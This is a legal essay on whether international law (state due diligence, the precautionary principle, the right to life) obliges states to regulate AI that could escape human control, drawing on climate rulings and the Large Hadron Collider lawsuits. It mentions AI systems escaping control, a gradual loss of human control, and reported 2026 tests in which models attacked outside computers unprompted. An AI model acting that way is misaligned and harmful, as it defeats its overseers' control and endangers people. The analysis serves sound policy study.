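States are not normally responsible for what private companies do. Under the climate opinion, however, a state can be responsible for its own failure to regulate a company's emissions, because its legislature, ministries and regulators are part of the state. A lawyer could therefore bring a similar claim about AI without showing that the government owned, directed or even supported the developer.

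A good precedent is the 1986 fire at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz, which polluted the Rhine. Although the Swiss government had not caused the fire, the International Law Commission records that it accepted responsibility for failing to prevent the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry.

A government also cannot excuse itself by saying that its own law gave it no power to act. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States complained that Britain had let private shipbuilders supply warships to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments usually take in domestic matters. The tribunal objected that this overlooked Britain's duty to change its laws if they were inadequate. A government whose statutes gave it no way to stop a dangerous AI training run would face the same objection.

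If a state breaches the duty, it must end the breach and may have to guarantee not to repeat it, even if no one has suffered harm. For AI, that could mean passing a law or suspending a licence. The duty does not generally ban risky activities. Under the Commission's articles, states that may suffer harm are entitled to consultation and a say in how to manage the risk, but they cannot veto the project.

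### Duties owed to all states

Before a disaster, it may be unclear which state is entitled to complain, since none has been injured yet. The climate opinion solves this problem for the climate by treating the duty as owed *erga omnes*, meaning to the international community as a whole. Any state may demand that another stop a breach, but only states that have suffered damage can claim compensation for themselves. Brunnée notes that the Court had never said this about preventing environmental harm beyond national borders.

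The reasoning does not transfer easily to AI, because the Court relied on every state's shared interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas, and AI systems are not a commons. A lawyer could argue that human survival is at least as much a common interest as clean air. That argument is persuasive for extinction, but weaker for a disaster confined to a few countries. Those countries might not need it, because the Commission's articles already give rights to any state likely to be affected. A dangerous system that could spread over the internet would put nearly every country in that group.

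Even if more states have standing to sue, they still need a court with jurisdiction. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, without either country's consent. The opinion would not bind either country, but it could settle whether the no-harm rule covers AI.

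### The reckless developer

In this case, management reads engineers' written warnings that its new system may escape control, trains it anyway, and millions of people die. The warnings are good evidence that a properly informed observer would have seen the risk, but the engineers sent them to the company, not the government. The government could reply under *Corfu Channel* that it did not know, but a court applying a due diligence standard would also ask why it did not know and whether its law required companies to report such warnings.

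Suppose the government had no licensing system, required no safety assessments and ignored published evidence about similar systems. If the duty extends to AI, the government would probably have been in breach even before training began. Another state could have complained then, if a court had jurisdiction.

If the government instead had a competent regulator and a reporting law, but the company hid the warnings, the government might have done everything that due diligence requires. In that case it would not be responsible under this rule, even though the deaths were the same. The duty also does not apply to the directors, since it binds only states.

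A company may also have its headquarters in one country and train the system in another, in which case the Commission's articles give priority to the country where the activity takes place. That country may know little about a foreign company's models, which was the difficulty after Bhopal. But the articles also provide for states to act jointly if more than one has jurisdiction, and the company's home government may be better able to obtain the warnings.

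### The gradual loss of control

The Court's treatment of cumulative harm seems to fit this case, because no single decision to rely on AI causes the loss, just as no single power station causes climate change. A government could not defend itself merely by arguing that each step was small or that other countries were doing the same.

The comparison fails on measurement. Scientists can estimate how much each country has emitted, and the Court relied on this when it rejected the argument that responsibility could not be divided. Lost human control has no similar unit. The International Law Commission also expects harm to be measurable by factual and objective standards, but many of the people affected here may have no measurable loss.

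Much of the loss would also be domestic. A country whose ministries can no longer function without AI suffers first, and the rule does not cover harm confined to that country's own territory. Other countries might be affected through markets or military competition, but the Commission deliberately left economic and social policies out of its articles.

The related duty to co-operate would be more useful if it applied. The Court based it partly on the reasoning that states acting separately may achieve little. Rivalry helps to drive the handover to AI, so a government that slowed down alone might only put itself at a disadvantage. On climate, the Court required states to make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action, but not to conclude a treaty.

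## The precautionary principle

A government's duties under the no-harm rule depend partly on what it knows, and no government knows whether an AI system could escape human control. Under the precautionary principle, such uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious damage. Small island states relied on this principle in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when scientists agreed less about the human causes of climate change than they do now. Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, Robert van Lierop, explained why the island states could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The lawyers Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden quote him in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* and make a similar argument about AI.

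### Three versions of the principle

The best-known wording of the principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It asks states to apply a precautionary approach widely, according to their capabilities. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

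Principle 15 only prevents a government from using scientific uncertainty to justify inaction on a serious threat. The government can still argue that the available measures would cost too much or would not work. The UN climate convention of the same year is slightly weaker because it provides that uncertainty "should not" be a reason for delay, while Principle 15 uses "shall not".

Governments also use the principle as permission to act before the evidence is complete. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a member may adopt provisional measures based on the available information when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted restrictions when studies were inconclusive, provided the restrictions were objective and did not discriminate. Such permission helps a government that wants to regulate and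 expects a challenge from a company or trading partner.

The most demanding version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a serious threat creates a duty to act. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote that precaution could be understood "potentially as an obligation to take action". The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst states the duty without that qualification, writing that effective and proportional action "must be taken" if there are reasonable grounds to fear serious or irreversible harm to the environment.

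These differences determine how the law treats a government when a risk it allowed never materialises. Suppose a company reads written warnings that its new system may escape but trains it anyway, the government knows about the warnings and lets the training go ahead, and nothing happens. If precaution only removes an excuse, the government cannot say that nobody had proved the danger, but it can say that it considered the warnings and found every available measure too costly. If precaution is a permission, the government did nothing wrong, although it could lawfully have stopped the company. If precaution is a duty, the government broke the law even though nobody was hurt. In all three versions a court would judge the decision by what people knew at the time, so it would not need to find out whether the system could have escaped.

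### Its status in international law

Lawyers disagree about whether the principle binds states that have not accepted it in a treaty. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is not binding in itself. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered what a state owes when it sponsors a company to explore the deep seabed. It found that the mining regulations made Principle 15 binding on sponsoring states by requiring them to follow it. The chamber added that precaution is part of due diligence even where the regulations do not apply. A state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when scientific evidence about them is insufficient.

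The chamber was less definite about customary law. It found that so many treaties had adopted the precautionary approach that there was now "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". The full tribunal repeated this sentence thirteen years later in its climate opinion, ITLOS (2024), but did not say the trend was complete. It did not need to, because it found a basis for requiring precaution in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Convention's definition of marine pollution includes potential harm, so the tribunal concluded that states must apply the precautionary approach when they regulate greenhouse gases that affect the sea.

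The International Court of Justice was more guarded the following year in its climate opinion, published in full in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The Court wrote that states "are required" to act where there is reliable evidence of a risk, but only that they "should" not delay where the science is uncertain. It agreed with the seabed chamber that ignoring plausible risks breaches due diligence, and concluded that precaution, "where applicable", guides states on how much care to take. It listed the duties to prevent harm and to co-operate as customary law, and precaution among the guiding principles for interpreting other rules. On this approach, a state cannot be in breach of the precautionary principle alone, but ignoring a plausible danger can breach its duty to prevent harm.

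Two trade disputes are the usual evidence on the other side. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body considered an EU ban on beef from cattle raised with growth hormones. It observed that the precautionary principle, "at least outside the field of international environmental law ...". It held that precaution did not by itself displace the ordinary reading of the food-safety agreement, and the EU lost because its ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment. But the Appellate Body also accepted that a responsible government may rely in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists, particularly when human life is at risk.

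The second dispute concerned genetically modified products. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's approval procedures and restrictions in individual member states. In 2006 a WTO panel found that each type of measure broke the rules in at least some respects, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Our World Is Not for Sale, a network that campaigns on trade, reports that the panel noted no international court had yet authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. The panel declined to settle the matter because it could decide the case without doing so.

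The panel's remark is now partly out of date, because three judicial bodies have since treated precaution as part of due diligence, if the seabed chamber is counted separately. But all three did so in advisory opinions on the environment, so the Appellate Body's doubt still stands for other fields, which include AI.

### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment. It also argues that AI poses a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and concludes that the principle therefore requires states to regulate AI to reduce the threat, even though scientists disagree about it.

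The three lawyers cite many treaties, on subjects including the ozone layer, air pollution, fish stocks, dumping at sea and biodiversity, as evidence that precaution is a general principle. They also cite how states regulate environmental risks. They add that many national legal systems adopted precaution before international law did, but their two examples, the United States and the EU, do not show that it is common to legal systems worldwide. The treaties show wide acceptance, but mostly of a principle of environmental law, which is narrower than a general principle of international law. If the principle grew out of these treaties, it is the kind that the UAE found hard to distinguish from custom. The judges have recognised only a trend towards precaution becoming custom.

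A lawyer could instead rely on due diligence, since it already includes precaution. But as with the no-harm rule, it is unclear whether due diligence extends beyond the environment.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden give two arguments for applying the precautionary principle outside environmental law. First, they cite the treaties on toxic chemicals and genetically modified organisms, the WTO food-safety agreement, and the EU courts, which have applied the principle to medicines and consumer products even though the EU's treaty mentions it only for the environment. Second, they argue from the principle's purpose, since environmental law grew out of concern for people. The Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development", and the 1972 Stockholm Declaration described both the natural and the man-made environment as essential to the enjoyment of the right to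 life.

Trouwborst disagrees, writing in 2007 that in general international law the principle's reach "is restricted to the environment". He is also one of the clearest supporters of a duty to act, so a lawyer who quotes him to support a duty to act on AI risks has to explain why he is wrong about the principle's scope.

The examples from health do not settle the disagreement. Governments extended precaution to chemicals and food through agreed texts, and an EU court can extend it only within the EU. No comparable text exists for AI. The argument from purpose is too broad, because many laws protect people, including those on murder and road safety, and nobody infers that environmental principles govern them all. A better argument might start from the word "environment", which the International Court of Justice has described as including "the very health of human beings, including generations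 unborn". An AI system that released a pathogen or poisoned a water supply would cause environmental harm even on Trouwborst's view, but the gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines would not, unless a court interpreted "environment" much more broadly.

Extinction would be both serious and irreversible, but it is harder to establish that AI poses a threat of it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes risks that scientists agree exist, risks that they accept as possible but cannot quantify, and dangers whose existence they dispute, and it places extinction by AI in the third group. Its evidence is mainly expert opinion, such as a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Opponents call such fears invented. When California considered a safety law for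 advanced models, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that it would make developers "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats".

Courts have mostly relied on precaution when the threat was well documented. In 1999, for example, Australia and New Zealand asked ITLOS to restrain Japan's fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The tribunal said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but still found that the parties should take measures urgently. The scientific uncertainty it described was about which measures would conserve the stock. Similarly, both climate opinions rest on thousands of pages of agreed science. Seabed mining is a closer comparison to AI because its effects were still largely unknown when the chamber considered it, and the chamber asked only for plausible indications of risk.

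That is a low standard, and AI probably meets it for some kinds of harm. In the British government's tests of July 2026, models attacked outside computers without being instructed to. Extinction would require several further steps, for which there is no comparable evidence. But if a government may act on a respected minority view, as the Appellate Body held, the judgment of many qualified researchers carries some weight.

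Even if all of this is right, it would not oblige states to regulate. Principle 15 only removes an excuse for inaction, so the duty to act has to come from elsewhere. It could come from the duty to prevent harm or from the right to life, which is why the three lawyers turn to that right. They admit that the exact meaning of the principle "remains unclear", and they set out the permissive reading as a weaker alternative. That reading would mainly help states defend restrictions they had chosen to impose. If a country restricted imports of an AI product and its trading partners complained, it could argue that WTO law does not require full scientific certainty.

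If there is a duty, co-operation is probably its least disputed part. In 2001 Ireland brought a case against Britain over the MOX plant, a nuclear fuel factory on the Irish Sea, and ITLOS ordered the two countries to exchange information about the risks, citing "prudence and caution". By analogy, a government that learned of a dangerous ability in a model would have to tell other governments, whether or not it had to stop the developer. More demanding duties would vary with a state's expertise, because the seabed chamber held that they depend on its knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. Britain, which has its own testing institute, would therefore have stricter duties than an equally rich country without one.

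### Risks on both sides

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he says it threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Suppose a regulator must block anything that might cause serious and irreversible damage. Training a powerful AI model might, so the regulator must block it. But the model might also have helped scientists design a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic, so blocking it might cause such damage too. The principle appears to give an answer only if the regulator looks at the risks of one option and ignores those of the other.

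Critics of AI regulation make a similar point about lost benefits. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks, because the benefits of progress are certain and there is no consensus about the danger. He asks why anyone should discount those benefits more than the risks of harm. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that applying the precautionary principle to AI would slow economic growth and social progress. Delay could also lead to the deaths of patients whom a better system would have saved. Even UNESCO's Recommendation on AI, which supports regulation, encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, including against outbreaks of disease.

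McGinnis would wait until regulators know more. Waiting is sensible if warnings arrive before the disaster and leave enough time to respond, as the incidents of July 2026 arguably did, but it is a poor plan if the first clear sign that a system is dangerous is its escape. The critics are also wrong to treat Sunstein as an ally on existential risk, because he accepts precaution for some catastrophes.

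Cass Sunstein proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these, he writes, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". Under his principle, regulators need less evidence than usual that the harm is probable, but they should still choose the cheapest means of achieving their aim. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden conclude that this principle would justify regulating AI.

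Sunstein's revised principle gives a clear answer when only one option could lead to catastrophe. The slower growth and later medicines that could result from restricting AI are serious losses, but humanity would recover from them. If restricting AI could also be catastrophic, perhaps because a less careful country would build the same system or because people would face the next pandemic without AI's help, the regulator faces Sunstein's original problem, that precaution counts against both options. The revised principle also applies only when the probabilities can't be reliably estimated. Many experts do give a probability for an AI catastrophe, but their figures differ enormously. An official would have to decide whether these figures are real estimates, in which case the principle doesn't apply, or only expressions of unease.

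### A worked example with invented figures

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a government must decide whether to let a company train a new system now or make the company wait a year for safety work. If the system escapes, it kills all eight billion people alive. Waiting eliminates this danger but delays new medicines, so two million patients die who would otherwise have lived.

One method is to compare expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. The alternative, worst-case reasoning, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probability.

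| Chance of escape if training starts now | Expected deaths: train now | Expected deaths: wait | Lower expected deaths | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 2,000,000 | Train now | Wait |
| 1 in 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Equal | Wait |
| 1 in 100 | 80,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Wait | Wait |

To minimise expected deaths, the government should wait if the probability of disaster is above 1 in 4,000 (two million divided by eight billion, or 0.025%) and let the training go ahead if it is below. Worst-case reasoning favours waiting in every row, and would still do so if the chance were one in a trillion. Few people would accept two million certain deaths to avoid such a remote danger, which is a good reason not to read the precautionary principle as a rule about worst cases.

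The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. In general it equals D / (r × N), where D is the number of deaths from waiting, N is the number of deaths in the disaster, and r is the share of the danger that waiting removes. If a year of safety work removes only half the danger, the break-even point doubles to 1 in 2,000. If it removes one hundredth, the break-even point rises to 1 in 40. If waiting removes all the danger but the disaster would kill ten million people, the delay is justified only if the disaster's probability is above 1 in 5. Counting future generations among the victims of extinction lowers the break-even point.

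Worst-case reasoning fails in a different way if waiting would still leave some risk of extinction. Extinction is then the worst outcome of both waiting and proceeding, so comparing worst outcomes gives no reason to wait, even if safety work done in the meantime would remove 99% of the risk.

The precautionary principle matters when officials cannot tell whether the chance of extinction is above or below the break-even point. Sunstein's margin of safety then favours waiting, while McGinnis would let the training proceed. An official who believed the chance was 10% would not need the principle, because ordinary arithmetic already supports waiting. The principle would also not persuade an official who was sure the chance was below one in a million.

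### Measures, costs and the burden of proof

Principle 15 does not specify what a careful government must do, except that its measures should be cost-effective. For AI, the options range from a duty to report dangerous test results, through independent testing and licences, to a moratorium on training. Sunstein uses "cost-effective" to mean achieving a given aim at the lowest cost, which is different from asking whether the aim is worth the cost. The European Commission took a similar position in 2000, when it wrote that an economic cost-benefit analysis could not by itself settle whether a precautionary measure is proportionate.

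A regulator cannot judge whether a measure is cost-effective until it has an aim. On climate change, ITLOS could refer to the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and to timetables for cutting emissions, but it still held that science alone should not determine which measures are necessary. Governments have agreed on no comparable limit for AI, such as a maximum acceptable chance of losing control. Without one, a regulator can call its measure cost-effective whether it demands a test report or bans training.

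*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American free-market think tank AEI, argues that precautionary rules designed for older AI, such as systems that sort large sets of data, do not suit large language models. It recommends regulating specific applications case by case. That could work for a model that advises doctors or drafts contracts, but it would miss a system that escaped during training, before it had any application.

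The precautionary principle also leaves open who must prove what. AEI gives the example of medicines, which a company may not sell in the United States until it has tested them extensively and shown that they meet acceptable safety standards. Some environmental texts take the same approach. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) provides that an activity "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand its possible harmful effects. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to produce studies showing that the dumping would be harmless.

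*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recommends a similar reversal of the burden of proof for AI, under which no one could market a system until its potential harmful effects, including any existential threat, were "fully understood". The paper concedes that this reading of the principle does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading in *Pulp Mills*, holding that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

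The comparison with medicines also has limits. A dangerous drug usually harms some of the volunteers in a trial, and the company stops developing it, but a trial of an AI system that might escape could itself cause the disaster. A rule about marketing would also come too late for a danger that arises in training. And because nobody fully understands how today's models work, a strict version of the test would amount to a ban.

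Trade law tends to put the burden of proof on governments. Vecchione, in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?*, argues that WTO case law has prevented any real application of the precautionary principle, because a country that restricts a product for lack of sufficient evidence has to give evidence that it is insufficient. She thinks a later dispute, *US – Continued Suspension*, began to offer a way around this requirement.

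When a risk has not materialised, the legal outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, because neither the company nor the government can prove whether the AI system will stay under control. The company is not allowed to train the system if it has to prove safety, and the government is not allowed to intervene if it has to prove danger.

Christopher Weeramantry, a judge of the International Court of Justice, gave a reason for reversing the burden of proof that suggests a possible compromise. Dissenting in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests, he pointed out that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. This is true of AI developers, who have the test results and the engineers' warnings. It supports making them hand over that information before training begins, which they can do, more strongly than it supports making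 them prove that nothing will go wrong. A regulator would then have to decide on incomplete evidence, but that evidence would include the test results and warnings.

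## The right to life, and lawsuits against risky science

Few international courts would hear an individual's complaint that her government had ignored the precautionary principle. But human rights courts and committees do hear individuals, and some treat precaution as part of the right to life. That right is therefore the most direct basis in international law for a citizen to argue that a state must regulate dangerous AI. In 2008, some opponents of a particle accelerator near Geneva used it when they asked judges to stop an experiment they thought might destroy the Earth.

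### The duty not to kill and the duty to protect

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, provides that "no one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life". This gives states a negative duty not to kill people without justification. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* explains that a killing is arbitrary if it has no legal basis, is out of proportion to its aim, or is unnecessary because a less harmful method was available. A police officer who shoots a gunman to save a hostage normally passes this test. A government laboratory that lost control of an AI system and caused human extinction would fail it, since no aim in research or defence could justify the result. But the negative duty covers only the state's own agents, so it does not cover the private companies that train most of the leading systems.

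Article 6 also requires the law to protect life, which gives states a positive obligation, meaning a duty to act. The main guide to this duty is *General comment No. 36* (2018) from the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty. Under the comment, states must take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats to life" from private people and companies, provided the measures do not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. General comments are not binding, but courts often rely on them.

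The Committee advised states to plan for "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services, and it opposed autonomous weapons unless their use has been shown to respect the right to life. It did not discuss loss of control over AI. Since at least 1984, however, it has treated dangers to all of humanity as falling under this right. In a comment that year, reprinted in *General Comments and Recommendations*, it counted the design and testing of nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life.

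The European Court of Human Rights enforces a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 2 protects life. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), it considered the mudslides that hit the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000. The Court held that Russia had violated Article 2 because the authorities had left damaged defences unrepaired and had not warned residents properly. The duty to protect life therefore extends to threats that don't come from a person, and Druzin, Boute and Ramsden infer that it would cover an AI system acting outside anyone's control. Under the judgment, states must also regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities, and make everyone concerned take practical steps to protect people at risk. Each state may choose its own means, but the Court allows less freedom over man-made dangers than over natural disasters.

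### Why the right reaches companies only through states

Human rights law developed to restrain governments, so a company that trains a dangerous model does not itself violate Article 6. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies are expected to respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding. The three lawyers accept that international law may one day bind companies directly. Meanwhile, they argue, the state must regulate them, investigate any deaths and prosecute those at fault. They reject unpredictability as an excuse. In their view, someone who knows they cannot predict what a complex system will do and goes ahead anyway should bear more responsibility for the result.

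Climate campaigners have already taken governments to human rights tribunals, and the three lawyers think campaigners could do the same over AI. They add that the right to life is also customary law and so binds states outside the treaties. This matters for China, which signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. But it is easier to show that states accept a ban on arbitrary killing as custom than that they accept a duty to regulate uncertain risks created by private actors.

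Having a forum is also only a limited advantage. The Human Rights Committee can hear an individual's complaint only against a state that has joined a separate protocol, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom have not. The European Court of Human Rights can hear cases against the United Kingdom, but an American who feared a model trained in California could not take the United States to any international human rights court. The Committee can still question the US government without a complaint when it reviews the country's periodic reports.

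### How real and immediate the risk must be

The usual European test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and killed his father. A state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk to the life" of an identified person and did not do what they reasonably could to prevent it. The family lost this claim because the police had not had enough evidence of such a risk. Almost any claim about AI brought before a disaster would fail this test.

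*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that later decisions have moved beyond it. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court held Turkey responsible for a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed people living nearby. In *Kolyadenko v. Russia* (2012), it found a violation after water released from a reservoir flooded homes, even though the applicants had survived. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has advised that states must follow the precautionary principle to protect life from serious and irreversible environmental damage. Yuval Shany, lead author of General comment No. 36, said that intervening only at the last minute would be too late.

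These decisions help a claimant less than the article suggests. The explosion and the flood had both happened, and nobody disputed that methane explodes or that reservoirs can flood. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered a future danger, the effect of rising seas on low-lying islands over the next 10 to 15 years. It upheld the islanders' complaint on other rights but found no violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. So a danger need not be immediate, but it must be real, and people dispute whether the danger of extinction by AI is real. General comment No. 36 mentions precaution only in its paragraph on the environment, under which states should "pay due regard" to it.

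### Victims when everyone is at risk

To bring a case before the European Court, an applicant must be a victim of the violation and cannot sue simply on behalf of the public. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, decided in April 2024, four elderly women and an association complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The women argued that heatwaves endangered them in particular. The Court required each of them to show a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection, and it rejected their individual complaints because they did not meet this test. It let the association sue and found a violation of the right to private and family life, but left open whether the right to life applied.

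Individuals have found this test hard to meet. In its *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found that three people who wanted the government to ban fossil fuel sales had not shown that climate change affected them personally, through their age, health or failed crops. Maastricht University's commentary on the case, *Proving the Obvious*, says that one of them was a farmer who complained of heatwaves and crop failures. An association had joined them to represent the general public, but the Court declared the whole application inadmissible.

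The test suits harms that fall more heavily on some people than on others. If an AI system might kill everyone, no applicant is more exposed than anyone else, so it becomes harder for anyone to qualify as the threatened disaster grows. An association might avoid this problem, but the Court justified its exception for associations by the special features of climate change, including its status as a common concern of humankind. A lawyer could argue that human survival is also a common concern, but the judges would have to extend the exception to a danger on which scientists agree far less.

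### People abroad and future generations

A model trained in one country could kill people in every other country. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's territory or under its control, so it is uncertain whether victims abroad could rely on them. But the UN Human Rights Committee says a state must ensure that activities on its territory, including those of companies based there, are consistent with the right to life if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on people elsewhere. The Inter-American Court reached a similar conclusion about environmental damage in 2017.

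The European Court disagrees, at least on climate change. On the same day as the Swiss judgment, it rejected a complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because being affected by those countries' emissions did not place the applicants under their jurisdiction. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. If these views prevail, a French citizen could not use the right to life against the United States over a Californian developer, but an American citizen's right would still apply at home.

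Future people have a weaker claim to protection. General comment No. 36 refers to the ability of "present and future generations to enjoy the right to life", but it does so in the paragraph on environmental harm and does not explain how anyone could bring a claim for people who do not yet exist. In the Swiss case, the European Court accepted that later generations would bear a growing burden, but held that states owe their Convention obligations to people now alive.

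Under the right to life, extinction counts as the killing of about eight billion people. The loss of humanity's future, which distinguishes existential from catastrophic harm, has no separate weight, because people who are never born do not lose their lives. Climate change does not raise this difficulty, since its future victims will exist and some may one day sue. A claimant may not need the loss of future generations to count, because a foreseeable threat to everyone alive is serious enough to trigger the duty to protect life.

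### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French-Swiss border. CERN, an intergovernmental physics laboratory, built it to smash beams of particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some critics feared that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth.

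In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy and other bodies in Hawaii. Their main argument was that American agencies had helped build CERN's Large Hadron Collider without the environmental review that US law requires for a "major Federal action". They also warned of a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that might convert the planet into more of itself, and of a runaway reaction involving hypothetical particles called magnetic monopoles. The government relied on CERN's safety report, in which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues had found no risk from black holes or strangelets.

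The judge in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) dismissed the case on 26 September without deciding whether the collider was safe. She found that the United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had no vote in CERN's council. This was too little money and control to count as a major federal action. She had already rejected an argument based on Europe's precautionary principle because it was not part of American law. She wrote that Congress had not passed the environmental statute to let scientists' disagreements "proceed in federal court".

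Wagner lost his appeal on 24 August 2010, for a different reason. In *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that he lacked standing, the American counterpart of victim status. He needed to show a "credible threat of harm" but had shown only a speculative fear. The judges added that the US government did not control CERN, so the government had not caused the alleged danger and an order against it would not remove that danger. The decision is not a precedent, but the court is still strict about standing. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the court rejected a claim by minors and young adults against orders promoting fossil fuels, partly because the link to their injuries was too speculative.

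The government had also argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him because, as Tan summarises it in a law review's blog, the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. Neither court adopted this argument. If one had, no one could have sued over a threat that everyone shared.

A second group of critics went to the European Court of Human Rights on 26 August 2008, two weeks before the machine was due to start. Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights* describes them as physicists, professors and students, mostly from Germany and Austria. They alleged a violation of the right to life. According to Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine*, they also argued that the project's risk analysis did not meet the usual standards. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward* reports that their evidence included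 the theories of Otto Rössler, a German biochemist, and a new paper by the physicist Rainer Plaga.

They asked for interim measures, which are urgent orders that apply while a case is pending. The European Court of Human Rights refused on 29 August, three days after the filing, and gave no reasons. Its *Annual Report 2008* records about 3,200 requests for such orders that year. The Court granted almost 750, mostly in immigration and asylum cases, where the applicant usually faces a known danger, such as torture after deportation. The refusal did not decide the complaint about the right to life, which Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* described as still pending.

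The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) gave the fullest reasons, in a decision of 18 February. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Earth might have less than five years left. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments had disproved the danger. She relied on the right to life in Germany's constitution.

The judges held that a state must do more to protect life as the possible harm grows, even if the harm is less likely. If a scientific project might cause an "apocalyptic" disaster, that outcome must be practically impossible according to current science and technology. If scientists discuss such a disaster as a comprehensible possibility, or at least cannot fully exclude it, the authorities must take suitable precautions. If the state is taking part in the activity, it must stop.

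The woman still lost because the judges found that she had not explained coherently how the disaster could happen, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports. The Court required her to answer the evidence against her theory, not just challenge the government to disprove it. Otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a catastrophe. The Court also held that weighing scientific opinions is the government's job, and that judges only check whether the government has done it responsibly.

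### Small probabilities of total loss

None of these judges multiplied the probability of disaster by the number of people it would kill. If they had, and had treated the end of the world as an infinite loss, any probability above zero would have justified an injunction, however absurd the theory behind it. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, writes that the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction "begins to unravel" when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. The American courts avoided the problem through their rules on jurisdiction and standing. The German judges accepted a lower probability when the alleged harm was greater, but still required the claimant to explain how the harm could come about.

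This rule is sensible, but it depends on experts whom a judge has reason to trust. Johnson notes that every potential expert on the collider had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in surviving if the collider created a black hole. CERN's own theory division produced the safety report. Johnson suggests that judges examine the quality of the safety work instead of trying to settle the physics. They could ask whether the theory might be defective, whether the scientists made mistakes, and whether neglect or bias affected their conclusions. Arvidsson builds on this by proposing a legal review that would test the reliability of a risk assessment without estimating the probability of disaster. For AI, reviewers could ask who paid for a safety test and what happened to employees who disagreed with its results.

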